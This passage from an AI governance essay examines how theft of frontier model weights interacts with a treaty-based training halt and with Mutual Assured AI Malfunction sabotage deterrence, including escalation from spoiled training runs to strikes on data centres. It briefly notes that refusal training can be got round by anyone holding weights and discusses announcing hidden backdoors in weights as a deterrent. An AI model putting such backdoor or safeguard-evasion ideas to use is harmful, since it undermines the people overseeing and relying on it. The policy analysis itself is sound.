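None of the draft's fifteen articles requires governments to protect existing weights from theft, though the international body that runs the scheme must secure the models it inspects, and a list of preparatory steps recommends better security for AI projects. The draft relies instead on stopping training before anyone has built a dangerous model, in which case a stolen one wouldn't be dangerous either. Scher and colleagues say that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate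 much of AI development, governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures.

In August 2025 the treaty's designers thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through inference alone. That is harder to believe now that METR has found that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of AI. A treaty signed today would let people keep running the models behind this speedup, so it would need either the controls on inference that its designers hoped to avoid or much better security for weights.

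Other MIRI work does assume that weights are secure. Scher and Thiergart's plan for monitoring inference depends on this, and they list protecting weights among the jobs that must start early. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their study makes the same assumption. The study and the *Summary* also suggest training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. But the *Summary* says that no known defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting round such training.

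A halt also means developers must guard a model for longer. At today's pace, an unreleased model's weights lose their lead over free ones in perhaps eight to eleven months. Under a halt, the best model stays worth stealing until the halt ends. If thieves had a 5% chance of success each year, they would have a 40% chance over ten years and a 64% chance over twenty. Security would presumably improve, but thieves would need to succeed only once, because no newer model would replace the stolen one.

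### What a halt still achieves

Supporters of a halt can reasonably reply that the thief and the developer both have the best existing model, but neither can train a better one without a run that inspectors are looking for. Monitoring therefore still limits how capable AI becomes after the theft. It has failed to limit who has the most capable AI, however, and ageing will not change that under a halt.

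A halt also deprives the thief of other people's discoveries, which makes the reply stronger. In the earlier example, the thief's own research produces a quarter of the improvements it uses and goes 2.24 times as fast with the stolen model. While the rest of the field carries on, the cluster needed to train a 10^27 FLOP successor in six months shrinks to 10,000 H100s after about 23 months. If everyone else stops, the thief progresses at only 56% of the field's usual rate, and the same reduction takes about four and a half years. Under a treaty, inspectors could probably find clusters much smaller than that, so the thief would have to wait even longer to train the successor undetected.

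A single breakthrough could shorten the wait considerably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given result 7.2-fold. If the thief made an equally large advance at the start, the wait would fall from four and a half years to about 15 months. Scher and colleagues worry about such discoveries because there might be little warning, and a secret laboratory would give even less.

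A halt also gives defenders time. Scher and colleagues think that defenders may eventually be able to protect all critical computer systems against AI attacks, but that attackers will probably get the models they need before the defenders finish. If models stop improving, defenders can go on fixing software, replacing old equipment and stockpiling medical supplies while the thief's model stays the same. The stolen model would keep its rank but might become less dangerous in absolute terms. When the frontier keeps moving, roughly the opposite happens, because each newer model exposes more flaws.

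The strength of this reply depends on how capable the best model is when the halt begins. It would have been tolerable for a thief to keep the models of 2023 permanently. If models can already break into networks and speed up research, a halt prevents something worse but still leaves the thief with considerable capabilities.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

States might also hold back the frontier by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it feared that the rival was about to dominate it with AI or lose control of its own AI. It could begin by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally fire missiles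 at them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major powers can already do this to one another, so none of them can count on finishing a bid for dominance.

Sabotage of this kind makes theft more valuable. Suppose a state finishes a new model every six months, and a rival steals the latest one. The rival then corrupts the next training run, so the new model is no better than the stolen one. The stolen copy stays at the frontier for a year instead of six months. A thief who can get into a developer's systems to copy weights may well be able to corrupt a training run too.

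Hendrycks and colleagues put theft of weights on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert attacks that degrade training runs. But theft gives an existing model another owner, without reducing the number of powerful models in the world the way degrading a run does.

They accept that great powers will steal one another's model weights. Protecting weights against the most capable states, they say, would take years of extreme effort and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They would rather protect weights from terrorists and from employees who might publish them. They therefore never promised that their strategy would limit which great powers have the best models.

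Theft between great powers might make deterrence more stable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, and a state can reduce its disadvantage by stealing its rival's best model. Rivalry would then shift towards chips, because Hendrycks and colleagues think a country's power will depend on how many chips it has to run its AI, as well as on how capable that AI is. The United States gets far more AI computing power than China, so it would still have a large advantage if both countries had equally capable models.

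The weakness of spoiling training runs is that it doesn't affect what a state does with weights it already has. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear fully automated AI research, such as 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each working at 100 times human speed. Much of that work is inference. They also want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services, but it could be hard to tell from outside whether the copies in a building were answering customers or doing research. Destroying the building would stop both, but a government would have to be very sure of its intelligence before ordering that.

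*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, in which the threat of sabotage keeps dangerous systems from being built or used. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. An undetected theft weakens the first condition, because the victim doesn't know what its rival can do and may wrongly conclude that the rival is too far behind to need watching.

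Isolated networks and careful staff vetting keep out saboteurs as well as thieves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that relies on MAIM therefore has a reason to leave its own developers somewhat vulnerable, which also makes their weights easier to steal.

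Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a measure that partly avoids this trade-off. Developers could announce that they have put hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not this is true. A thief who believed them would have to test the model carefully or keep it away from important work, because using it might expose the thief's own systems. The stolen model would be less useful from the first day, even if the frontier had stopped moving.

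### If the victim speeds up

A government that discovers a theft might try to make the stolen model obsolete sooner. If its developers doubled their pace, the model would fall 8 points behind in half the time. In *AI 2027*, the victim pulls ahead after the theft, though mostly because it already has more chips. The leading companies are already moving about as fast as they can, so a significant increase in pace would probably require the government to pool their chips or remove restrictions on them. A faster pace would also not remove the abilities the thief already has.

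Speeding up makes an agreement to freeze harder to reach because the two sides want it at different times. The thief gains most from a freeze immediately after the theft, when it is level with the victim. The victim has a reason to wait because its lead grows every month. Once it is comfortably ahead, the victim may be happy to freeze the gap, but by then the thief has a reason to refuse. A victim with a large lead would have more to offer in negotiations, such as access to its models or chips, but a deal would require it to stop while it was ahead.

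If a state responds to theft by racing, its rival might sabotage the state's next training run, because under MAIM a sudden effort to pull ahead justifies sabotage. Losing that run would keep the stolen model current for longer. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race speeds them up.

The extra models also make any later agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become more difficult and expensive, and perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities advance before an agreement. They also expect chips to spread and governments to start building secret facilities. A hurried developer is likely to put off security measures that slow its work, and its newest models would be the most worth stealing.

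Even the prospect of a halt encourages theft. A model stolen the day before training stops doesn't age, so every intelligence service would know when its last and most valuable opportunity was. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. A successful theft at the start of the pause would reduce that to almost nothing. Governments that want a halt should therefore secure their developers' weights before they negotiate its date. The strongest protection is estimated to take between about one and five years, and the frontier could move 14 to 24 points in the first year.
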